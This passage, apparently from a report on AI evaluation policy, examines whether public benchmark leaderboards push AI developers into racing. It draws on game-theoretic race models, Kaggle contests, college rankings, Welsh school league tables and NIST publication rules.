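Suppose developer A scores 71 per cent and developer B scores 70. Suppose also that each extra point costs $1 million in tuning and that first place is worth $6 million more than second. B spends slightly over $1 million to take the lead, A spends a little to regain it, and they keep overtaking each other until A has spent $5 million. B would then have to spend more than $6 million to pass A, which is more than it would gain from first place, so it stops spending. With no one to hold off, A stops too, and B can again take the lead for slightly over $1 million.

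Chen and colleagues say that current benchmarks generally create games like this one, but their theorem allows a stable outcome when models are far apart on a test or when moving up a place is worth little. The theorem also covers only equilibria in which each developer settles on a definite amount of effort. The conditions for instability do seem easy to meet at the top of today's leaderboards, where scores are close and first place gets most of the attention. In one passage Chen and colleagues blame "sufficiently flat" rewards for the instability, but their theorem implies that steep rewards cause it and that rewards declining gently from place to place would reduce it.

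Chen and colleagues propose a protocol called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator trains every model on the same benchmark-specific data before scoring it. Tuning has diminishing returns, so once every model has had a lot of it, a developer gains very little by adding more. They tried this with models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. With no preliminary tuning, one model could overtake another after 18 extra training steps, or 144 examples. After every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, it would take 384,668 more. With enough preliminary tuning, the condition above holds for every place in the ranking, so the equilibrium exists, and in it developers do no benchmark tuning of their own and the ranking reflects capability.

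The figure of 384,668 steps comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data, so it is best read as "a very large number". The method also requires the evaluator to train every model it ranks, which for a closed model takes the developer's cooperation. A bigger limitation for the question of racing is that Chen and colleagues hold capability fixed. Like private test questions, tune-before-test makes a ranking more accurate without reducing the reward for coming first, so it might well increase the pressure to invest.

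### Catching up on the leaderboard

Raman and colleagues study exactly the decision that Chen and colleagues leave out, which is how much to invest in capability and in what. Each of their *N* developers divides its investment among categories such as coding and mathematics, and tries to maximise its average chance of beating a rival, minus its costs:

uᵢ = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σⱼ Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − c(Σₖ xᵢₖ)

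Here xᵢₖ is what developer *i* invests in category *k*. A production function, which can differ between developers, turns the whole set of investments into capabilities, and θᵢₖ is the resulting capability in category *k*. The function σ converts a difference in capability into a probability of winning, and equals one half when two developers have equal capability. The evaluator sets the weights wₖ, which add to 1. The first sum runs over all rivals *j*, and c is the cost of the total investment.

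The evaluator's choice of weights has some influence over what developers build. Suppose model A would win 73 per cent of comparisons with model B on coding and 27 per cent on writing. If the two skills count equally, A's overall chance of winning is 50 per cent. If coding gets three-quarters of the weight, A's chance rises to about 62 per cent, and any further improvement in coding raises it by 1.5 times as much as under equal weights.

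Raman and colleagues prove that developers with similar production functions can end up with similar strengths, while developers that are good at different things may specialise. Diminishing returns can also help developers that are behind catch up, provided they still have enough room to improve where they trail.

A developer's probability of winning changes gradually as a gap opens, but its rank changes all at once. Raman and colleagues show why this matters using two developers, for whom each unit of investment costs α and produces one unit of capability. In their model, τ measures how sharply the evaluation separates close competitors. If τ is greater than 4α, there is no stable outcome. When the two are level, each gains by pulling slightly ahead, and when one is ahead, the other does better by overtaking it or dropping out. This resembles the cycle in Chen and colleagues' game, except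 that here developers spend the money on capability. In theory, then, an evaluation that separates close competitors more sharply could keep developers racing.

To see what developers did, Raman and colleagues used LM Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories that the leaderboard reported throughout. The OpenRouter data covered 408 models over 620 days. The 213 models they could match to the leaderboard accounted for 71.3 per cent of the tokens.

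The study examined 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. For each category, it measured how far the old model had trailed the best rival and how much the new model improved on the old one. The analysis adjusted for each developer's usual improvement in each category and for general trends in each quarter. A gap 10 points larger predicted 4.8 points more improvement (95 per cent interval roughly 2.5 to 7.1). The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

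Chance could produce some of this catch-up. If bad luck makes a model's rating too low, its gap to rivals looks too large, and its successor seems to improve more than it did. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and the result barely changed. They also split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models on each half. Any catch-up between the halves had to be noise, and it was about a fifth of the main estimate. This check is approximate because those votes covered only four months and three of the eight categories.

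| Estimate | Extra improvement for a 10-point larger gap |
|---|---|
| All 106 new models | 4.8 points |
| New models in 2025 | 4.6 points |
| New models in 2026 | 8.5 points |
| Gap to the second-best rival | 4.9 points |
| Comparing categories within each new model | 9.5 points |
| Noise alone | 1.0 point |

The field also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53 per cent, over the 20th by 61 per cent and over the 50th by 66 per cent. A longer list of models would produce some of this by itself, since the 50th of 400 will usually be closer to the top than the 50th of 100. But the number of separate developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the trend is not only due to the same companies releasing more models.

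Developers kept some of their own strengths and weaknesses as they converged. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either better in every quarter than its overall rating would suggest or worse in every quarter. Google's and Meta's models tended to be relatively good at creative writing, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's at following instructions.

The 4.8 points do not prove that developers see where they are behind on the leaderboard and invest to catch up. Raman and colleagues write that their results "do not establish that evaluation causes the observed patterns of convergence". One of their checks, which separated a developer's weakness from its rival's strength, also counts against that reading. It found that developers improved mostly where they themselves were weak, and much less because a rival was unusually strong. A company that never looked at a leaderboard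 but worked on its own weak points would produce the same pattern, as would one that copied its competitors' published methods.

The ratings don't show how the developers improved, either. LM Arena measures which answers people prefer, and Singh and colleagues found in an experiment that training on Arena data alone can more than double a win rate on similar prompts. Some of the catching up may therefore come from tuning models to the Arena. The crowding matters in either case, because a developer can gain a place with less effort when models are close together. Chen and colleagues expect tuning to continue indefinitely under that condition.

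### The dispute over publishing capability results

People who work on AI safety have argued for years over whether publishing capability results speeds up the development they are worried about. Paul Christiano, a founder of the research group that became the evaluator METR, defended publication in the 2023 post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He accepted that such information might increase investment in AI but argued that it reduces risk overall, because developers and governments are less likely to take adequate precautions if they underestimate what systems can do. He also thought faster progress on language model agents was roughly neutral for safety, or even good, because people can read much of such agents' reasoning and because neglecting agents could lead to a more sudden jump later, when somebody builds good ones on top of stronger models.

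The argument resurfaced on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2026, in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Charlie_Guthmann, 2026). The benefits it listed included better forecasting, knowing when to raise the alarm, knowing which defences to build, and supporting the checks that an international treaty would need. The main cost it listed was faster AI development, which some commenters thought outweighed all the benefits. They argued that results attract investment by making progress more visible, that good tests help companies learn how to build more powerful systems, and that a clear target gives companies something to compete over.

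In a similar exchange, *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain*, the person asking saw how a benchmark would help someone building an AI to do machine learning research, but not how it would help a legislator. The reply was that anyone who wants to restrict AI needs a way to define a threshold, and that many policymakers do not yet believe AI will be a big deal.

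Much of the disagreement is about whether governments will act on what they learn. Sceptics on the forum said that earlier warnings had changed nothing, since companies had released the models anyway. That complaint was fair in February 2026 but is weaker now, because the public release of GPT-5.6 was delayed when the US government wanted to assess it. There is also disagreement about how much publication helps developers. They can already run existing tests themselves, so collecting known scores in one place probably adds little. A new test is more useful to them if it measures something they could not measure before, and the argument that publication speeds up development is strongest for such tests.

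Neither side has measured the effect on investment, and the share-price evidence is too weak to settle the question. But most of the benefits that defenders of publication list do not require a ranking, so a reader can agree with Christiano about publishing capability information and still think leaderboards are a bad way to publish it.

### Tuning, investing or testing less

When B's managers see that B is a point behind A, they can tune their model, invest more in capability, or release the next system with less testing. The evidence is by far the strongest for tuning. Meta's 27 private versions are documented, Singh and colleagues measured how much Arena data can help, and Chen and colleagues' game convincingly explains why developers would keep tuning.

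The evidence that rankings affect investment is moderate at best. OpenAI moved people and money to ChatGPT because Google was catching up, and Altman named first place on LM Arena as a goal. But falling usage and a strong rival product would probably have led to much the same decision without a leaderboard, just as ChatGPT's success led Google to a similar decision in 2022. The published rank may have influenced what OpenAI tried to improve more than how hard it tried. Raman and colleagues' results could equally be explained by companies investing in response to rankings or by companies fixing their own weaknesses.

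No comparable evidence links a published rank to shorter safety tests. The people who told the Financial Times in 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing time blamed competition with other companies, and the code red memo, as reported, was about ChatGPT's quality and OpenAI's priorities. This lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, because shorter testing is the response that outsiders are least able to see. Anyone can look up a model's score on LM Arena, but outsiders can't tell how many days of testing a developer skipped unless someone discloses it.

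## What knowing rivals' positions does to a race

Economists and political scientists have modelled races in which rivals choose how many precautions to give up for a better chance of finishing first, and the choice depends on what they know about each other. In an influential early model, this knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but in a later generalisation of that model, knowing a rival's position often makes the race safer.

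### Three levels of knowledge

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

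A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so at e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A weak team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions when µ is small, but gains very little by doing so when µ is large.

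In the first version of the race, no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams therefore choose the same level of safety, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and it values winning over losing at s × e. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = µ/(en).

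In the second version, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A weak team seldom wins, so it has little to lose from a riskier system and a lot to gain from a better chance of winning. It therefore takes fewer precautions than a strong team.

In the third version, everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team wins, and its safety depends only on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, capped at complete safety.

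| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

Suppose that A and B are the only teams, that enmity is 1 and that µ is 1.5. With no information, both choose a safety level of 0.75. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. If they know both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability.

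| Capabilities | Risk if they know nothing | Risk if they know their own | Risk if they know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.2, B 1.1 | 25% | 40% | 90% |
| A 1.2, B 0.2 | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 25% | 50% | 51.9% |

Most of the added danger comes from teams learning their own capability. Even a team with the highest possible capability, 1.5, chooses a safety level of 0.75, the same as it would without knowing its capability. Every weaker team chooses a lower level.

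Learning the rival's capability barely changes the average risk, but it makes individual races much safer or much more dangerous. The risk rises from 40 to 90 per cent when A and B are close, and falls to zero when they are far apart. In this example, exactly half of all possible races become safer. The average risk still rises slightly because safety can't go above 1. In one race in nine, the leader is more than 1 ahead, and the part of the lead beyond 1 adds no safety to offset the danger of the close races.

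With other values, the formulas give different comparisons:

| Setting | Know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Secrecy between the teams helps more when skill matters more. With private knowledge, a winner takes large risks only if it is weak. A weak team can win only if every other team is weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. With public knowledge, the winner takes large risks whenever the second team is close behind, which is much more common. When enmity is lower, public knowledge can be safer, as in the second row. Armstrong and colleagues point this out, although readers often remember only their general warning about too much information.

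Evaluators control only part of what developers know. Developers also test their own systems, so withholding results cannot return them to complete ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were in that position, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which methods would work. For today's developers, publication means knowing everyone's capability instead of only their own, which can make a race better or worse.

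### When a small lead does not settle the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous technology, and each has a performance k equal to its capability minus its safety. The probability that state i beats state j is

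P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a lead in performance affects the chance of winning. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. If m is 2, a state that gives up half of its precautions against an equally capable and fully careful rival wins 73 per cent of the time. If m is 6, it wins 95 per cent of the time. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

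Publishing capabilities has two opposing effects in this model. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little chance of winning and the stronger one can be careful and still expect to win. States that discover they are close give up precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger when decisiveness is low, and the second is larger when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge.

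Luck matters most to close rivals. For two states that know they are exactly equal, the equilibrium safety level is 2/(me), capped at 1, where m is decisiveness and e is enmity. With enmity at 0.9, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent at a decisiveness of 10 and 56 per cent at 5. At 2 it is zero, because a small advantage is no longer worth the extra danger. States with private knowledge react less as decisiveness falls, since they usually expect a larger gap, so the risk of disaster falls faster when knowledge is public.

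The models differ mainly in whether a slightly better performer is certain to win. In both, competitors with fixed capabilities run a single race for one prize and can trade safety for speed. Even at high decisiveness, the risk sometimes differs little between private and public knowledge. At the values in the main example, the 2013 formulas, which assume no luck, give a risk of 49.5 per cent in both conditions.

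Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Each state then relies partly on the other's precautions and takes fewer itself, so the race becomes more dangerous whatever the states know about each other's positions. This version is probably closer to AI, where the runner-up also releases its system.

Decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as a technology matures and people become surer of what will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. The American government then spent heavily to build the bomb quickly, and went ahead with the first test although some scientists feared it could ignite the atmosphere. The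 war is an obvious alternative explanation for the haste and the later secrecy.

The market for released AI models does not look very decisive. On OpenRouter, developers near the top of the leaderboard shared most of the traffic, apparently without needing to be first. A race to build a system that would give its owner a lasting advantage could be far more decisive. In the race models, decisiveness is a property of the technology, but a ranked list might raise it as well. If customers or investors reward first place, A's one-point lead over B is worth more on a ranked list than on an unordered list with the same scores. A and B could still see from an unordered list how close they are, so leaving out the ranks changes the reward for a small lead more than it changes what rivals know.

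The gaps between leading AI systems have narrowed since 2024, which makes the close races in these race models more relevant. An evaluator could not solve the problem by publishing only when the gap is large, because rivals would soon learn that silence meant a close race.

### Leaderboards in machine-learning contests

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides evidence of how real competitors respond. Contestants try to predict an outcome from data, such as which hotel a customer will book, and can submit improved predictions until the deadline. A public leaderboard shows everyone's scores as they arrive. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 of these contests, which averaged 894 teams and a prize of $30,489.

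All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so the researchers could not compare them with contests that lacked one. They estimated how strong the contestants were, how long a submission took and what it cost to make, and used these estimates to simulate each contest twice, once with the leaderboard and once with contestants seeing only their own scores. Hiding the leaderboard reduced the number of submissions by 21 per cent on average and the best score by 1.7 per cent. The fall came mainly from the stronger contestants. In about a fifth of the contests, though, the best score was higher without a leaderboard.

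In the records of the actual contests, when a submission raised the top score noticeably, teams that finished outside the top ten sent in about 4 per cent fewer submissions, while teams that finished in the top ten sent in about 5 per cent more. This resembles racing, as the strongest competitors worked harder when someone pulled ahead. But part of the pattern may be an artefact, because the researchers defined the strong group by its final rank, and teams that responded with extra work were more likely to finish near the top.

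Lemus and Marshall also ran a randomized experiment in which 220 students competed in 44 contests, with five students in each. Half of the contests had a leaderboard. The task was to fill in the missing values of a mathematical function. Each contest lasted ten days, and the winner received a $50 gift card. Contests with a leaderboard attracted about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 for those without. The best score was also higher with a leaderboard, by about 30 per cent of the average best score.

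The effect on submissions is much larger in the experiment than in the simulations, but the two made different comparisons. The students without a leaderboard received no feedback at all, not even their own scores. Some of them may have stopped because they could not tell whether a new submission was any better, whatever their rivals were doing. The experiment therefore roughly compares no feedback with full feedback. The simulations are closer to the comparison an evaluator of AI developers faces, and they suggest a smaller effect.

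Leaderboards had more effect in the simulations when submissions were expensive relative to the prize and when the strong contestants' scores varied widely. When submissions are expensive, contestants benefit more from knowing whether another attempt is worthwhile. When scores vary widely, the lead changes often, so a contestant who is behind has more reason to continue. In frontier AI, attempts seem to be expensive relative to the prize, and the leading developers' scores arguably vary widely.

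Extra effort in a Kaggle contest usually benefits the sponsor, who gets better predictions, but it may leave the contestants worse off. In most of the 57 contests, the estimated cost of all the submissions exceeded the prize. The study is evidence that leaderboards can increase investment, but it provides no evidence about their effect on precautions, because the contests had no equivalent of a safety test that a team could skip.

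Contestants who fell behind were more likely to quit, roughly as Emery-Xu and colleagues would predict, but this link almost vanished among the stronger teams. In the AI race experiment mentioned earlier, participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A developer that learns it is far behind may therefore give up, or it may take bigger risks, especially if it still thinks it can win.

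### What a public report tells a rival

In the models, publication reveals something that rivals did not know. This is mostly untrue of released AI systems, because developers can buy access to each other's systems and test them. A test with private questions is a partial exception, because rivals cannot run it, though they can write similar questions of their own.

A released system also shows where a rival stood when it finished building that system, but the next stage of the race depends on what the rival has now. A leaderboard of released systems therefore gives developers outdated information about each other.

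This weakens the argument that evaluators create a race by telling rivals where they stand. The same point does not apply to customers and investors, who often cannot or do not run their own tests. If a ranking sends them to the leader, coming second is worth less. In the 2013 model, this amounts to higher enmity. With two teams, public knowledge and µ at 1.5, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 30 to 52 per cent. At the higher enmity, moving from private to public knowledge adds only 2 percentage points. Information has a larger effect with µ at 4, where raising enmity adds 11 points and publishing capabilities adds 15.

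Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also emphasise money. In their model, a large enough market makes firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect to lose by building it. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it makes the outcome safer or more dangerous depends on the size of the market. A ranking that only moves customers from B to A is therefore less of a concern for evaluators than one that persuades investors to put more money into the whole industry. The evidence on investors is too weak to say how often either happens.

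Unreleased systems are different because rivals cannot buy access to them. Some evaluators do have access. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Publishing a ranking of those models would give each developer information it could not easily get otherwise.

Even a safety warning can reveal a developer's progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, such as by repairing software. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so a rival that hears the warning also learns that the laboratory is probably ahead.

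In Ding's numerical example, 70 per cent of laboratories with evidence of danger are at an advanced stage. The rival prefers to speed up if it thinks the chance that a laboratory is advanced is above 60 per cent. If an evaluator published every dangerous finding, the rival would therefore speed up after each one. When laboratories can choose whether to issue a warning, the advanced ones stay silent more often because they have more to lose. In one version of the example, 18 per cent of them issue a warning, compared with 28 per cent of the others. The rival knows this and speeds up after only 61 per cent of warnings.

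The effect on safety depends on how much the defenders gain. In the example, their precautions cut the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up adds 4. Publishing every finding would therefore raise the risk by 1 point per report, while a voluntary warning lowers it by about 0.6 on average. Ding chose these numbers for illustration. More generally, when a laboratory gains nothing from warning people except a lower risk of a shared accident, voluntary warnings make everyone safer on average, even though some lead a rival to speed up. This may not hold if the laboratory is also rewarded in other ways for reporting.

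Ding compares the model with two events in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded its programme giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools, but that programme had been running since February, and public records do not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. The second event is clearer evidence of a response. OpenAI said that it had started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This was a mathematical project, and nobody had reported that precautions were relaxed, but it shows how quickly a developer can act on news of a rival's progress. Because OpenAI was responding to rumours, an evaluator would not have prevented the response by withholding results.

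### How secrecy can make a race worse

When rivals keep their positions secret, they still guess at each other's, and their guesses may be more alarming than the truth. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The United States responded by rapidly building more of its own. When it learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

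Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to show how private information can drive a state that believes it is behind to take risks. They argue that accurate information might have prevented a dangerous race. But while secrecy may have started the build-up, the United States continued it after discovering the mistake in 1961, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

The same study gives an example where secrecy seems to have helped. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals, who did not know how far it had progressed. The researchers contrast this with the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, after which the United States gave its own delayed satellite programme higher priority. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases cannot show how often secrecy helps.

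A stronger argument for openness is that secrecy, as Armstrong and colleagues noted, can damage trust and make agreements to slow down harder to reach. Reaching such agreements is now a practical problem. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined it, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study whether two firms could restrain themselves without an outside authority. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the fastest possible development. Both firms face a risk of disaster when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research. The firms can hold development to the pace of safety research if each expects that the other would respond to faster development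 by racing.

This threat works less well when firms can hide their internal models. Suppose rivals learn of a new model only when its developer releases it, after a delay L. A firm that breaks away can develop at full speed throughout the delay and gain a lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of the maximum speed. If g is one half and the delay is six months, the lead is three months of full-speed work. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough. If the risk is low enough, they race however short the delay is, and if it is high enough, they can sustain restraint at any delay.

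Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an evaluator such as METR working inside them. This appears to conflict with Ding's result, which also concerns news about unreleased systems, but the two models give the rival different incentives. In Ding's model, the rival has no understanding with the laboratory and learns that catching up has become more valuable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm has reason to hold back as long as the other does, so news that its rival is still holding back gives it a reason to keep doing the same.

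Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always make firms more likely to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can permanently stop development. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes a bad bet, and both may continue until disaster. If each firm can see immediately and with certainty that the other has stopped, and trusts the other to act rationally, both stop when the risk is high enough. But if they are unsure whether the rival would ever stop, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to go first. In the model, speeding up detection can therefore prevent an early stop, until detection becomes fast enough to make one possible again.

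To check an agreement to slow down, a firm needs to know whether its rival has slowed down, including on unreleased systems. A leaderboard of released systems does not show this, but an inspector could report it to the firms confidentially, without ranking them.

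## Publishing results without a ranked list

The smallest change an evaluator can make to a leaderboard is to remove the ranks and list the developers and their scores alphabetically or in random order. Readers still see every score and can work out who came first. How much this reduces the pressure to race depends on how many readers do so and whether someone else publishes a ranking.

### Colleges in rank order and in alphabetical order

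U.S. News ranks undergraduate colleges but has sometimes listed them alphabetically. *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) used this to study how much the presentation affected applications. When the magazine printed ranks, a college that rose one place received about 1 percentage point more applications. When it listed colleges alphabetically, rank had no effect on applications, although readers still had data on each college's quality and an explanation of how the magazine calculated the rankings.

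A simple comparison of ranks and applications would be misleading because good colleges tend to rank highly and would attract applicants anyway. Luca and Smith avoided this problem by using changes in the magazine's formula, as Meyer, Hanson and Hickman (2017) explain in *Perceptions of Institutional Quality*. A new formula can move a college up or down the list even when the college has not changed. The result is close to the law school estimate of 19 applications per place in the ranking, which is about 1 per cent of the number Wisconsin's law school received before its drop.

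Luca and Smith attribute the difference to salience. *Rethinking National University Rankings* quotes their definition: "the simplicity of determining a given college's ranking". Readers of an alphabetical list had to apply the magazine's formula to the data to rank the colleges, whereas readers of a table with one score for each of six AI developers only have to compare the numbers. Shuffling the rows would hardly slow down anyone who reads the whole table. An unordered list probably works much better if the evaluator also leaves out the overall score and reports several separate results for each system.

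The alphabetical list may also have made the information less useful. Luca and Smith's finding that rank had no effect in that format is consistent with two explanations. Students may have ignored changes in the ranking formula, which an evaluator would welcome, because the colleges were the same as before and the students lost nothing. Or they may have stopped comparing colleges on quality altogether, which should worry an evaluator.

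Readers react to layout even when they can see the ranks. Meyer and colleagues studied the national universities and liberal arts colleges that U.S. News ranked between 2004 and 2013. The printed guide always had a page break after the top 50. When a college fell past that break, its applications dropped by 2 to 6 per cent, or 400 to 1,200 applicants for a university with 20,000. Falling one place elsewhere on the list reduced applications by 1 per cent, so crossing the page break had the same effect as falling two to six places.

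The colleges on either side of the break were about equally good. U.S. News printed an overall quality score from 0 to 100 alongside the ranks, and Meyer and colleagues found no sudden drop in that score after 50th place. They found weaker signs of a similar fall in applications at 100, and no signs of one at ranks with no special significance. The effect at 50 was smaller in later years. Surveys and search data suggest that the printed guide was becoming less important by then.

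Bowman and Bastedo (2009), in *Getting on the Front Page*, had already reported that reaching the front page improved a college's admissions figures the following year. But in the years they studied, the magazine gave no numbers to colleges outside the top 50, so they could not easily separate the effect of the page from the effect of quality. Meyer and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they had ranks and scores on both sides of the cutoff. A website that shows ten AI models and hides the rest behind a button might similarly affect the developer that comes 11th.

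### When Wales dropped its league tables

The college studies show how readers react to a ranking. A decision by the Welsh government provides evidence of how ranked institutions react when a ranking ends. From 1992, the authorities in England and Wales published every secondary school's exam results each year, and newspapers used them to print league tables. In July 2001, the Welsh Assembly Government announced that it would stop publishing the tables, while England continued.

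*A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) compared Welsh schools with similar English ones before and after the change. The two countries had almost identical school systems until then, and their pupils took comparable exams (GCSEs) at 16. The comparison adjusted for pupils' earlier test scores and for each school's poverty rate and spending.

After the tables ended, Welsh pupils scored an average of 1.92 GCSE grades lower than expected from the comparison with England, or roughly one grade lower in two subjects. The share of pupils with at least five good passes, which newspapers used to rank schools, was also 3.4 percentage points lower. These effects are fairly large for a change in what a government publishes. Burgess and colleagues compare them to optimistic estimates of the gains from cutting class sizes by about 30 per cent.

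Burgess and colleagues conclude that gaming was not the main explanation for the earlier success. A school can game its share of good passes by concentrating on pupils just below the pass mark. If schools had mainly done this, ending the tables would have reduced that share much more than it reduced average grades, which newspapers did not use to rank schools. The two fell by about the same amount relative to the usual differences between schools. This suggests that the tables had led schools to teach better, although the two measures overlap a good deal because both come from the same exams.

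A general decline in Welsh education could also have lowered the results. Burgess and colleagues checked for this by looking at primary schools, for which Wales had never published league tables. Welsh primary schools improved relative to English ones over the period, which makes a general decline less likely, although the primary data were harder to compare. The estimated effect on secondary schools varied from year to year, from 3.88 grades in 2006 to 2.03 in 2008.

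The Welsh government still published each school's figures separately, and local officials still used them to question schools about their performance. In Cardiff, 12 of the 17 secondary schools reported their main result on their websites or in their annual reports. The five that did not had significantly lower results than the local average. Removing the official side-by-side comparison seems to have been enough to change how schools performed.

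For schools this was a bad outcome, and the University of Bristol says that publicity about the research contributed to Wales reversing the policy in 2011. An evaluator who wants AI developers to put less effort into the ranked measure would be aiming for a similar fall. That fall would be good news if developers slowed their capability work and kept up their safety testing, but much less welcome if they became less careful about everything. The Welsh study measured only exam results, so it can't be used to tell which is more likely.

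The Welsh effect did not appear in the top quarter of schools, and schools with the poorest and lowest-attaining pupils fell furthest behind. If AI developers responded in the same way, dropping the ranking would slow the followers and leave the leaders racing. In the simulated Kaggle contests, however, hiding the leaderboard lowered the best score mainly by affecting the stronger contestants. The contests are probably the better guide, because the leading AI developers, like the strongest contestants, are competing closely for first place, whereas a successful school was in little danger of losing pupils.

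### Hugging Face and the NIST rules

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used to run a ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. It evaluated more than 11,000 models from 2023 onwards, according to the company's evaluation team. Hugging Face later replaced all the tests. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that developers had trained some models on test questions and that some tests contained mistakes.

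The company retired the leaderboard in March 2025. In the announcement on its site, burtenshaw gave little explanation and did not mention racing, but listed other leaderboards that people could use and said that sharing the work was more sustainable than "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs". One user objected that the remaining lists covered only the big providers' models, and complained of having lost the means to "compete with other models". Dropping a public ranking can therefore hurt small developers more than large ones, which have other ways to get noticed.

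Hugging Face continued to support rankings by launching Community Evals in February 2026. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), the system lets benchmark owners host leaderboards on the site and automatically collects scores from the pages where developers publish their models. In its announcement, *Community Evals* (2026), Hugging Face complained that models were scoring above 90 per cent on old tests and still failing at practical work. Community Evals replaced one central ranking with potentially many, which may spread the competitive pressure on developers more thinly but was never meant to reduce it.

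The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has rules that come much closer to serving this purpose. Since 1996, NIST has run speaker recognition evaluations, in which systems try to identify people by their voices. Participants can publish their own results but cannot publicly compare them with those of other named participants without written consent (NIST, 2024). They also cannot advertise their rank or claim to have won. NIST bars teams that break these rules from future evaluations until they commit to following them.

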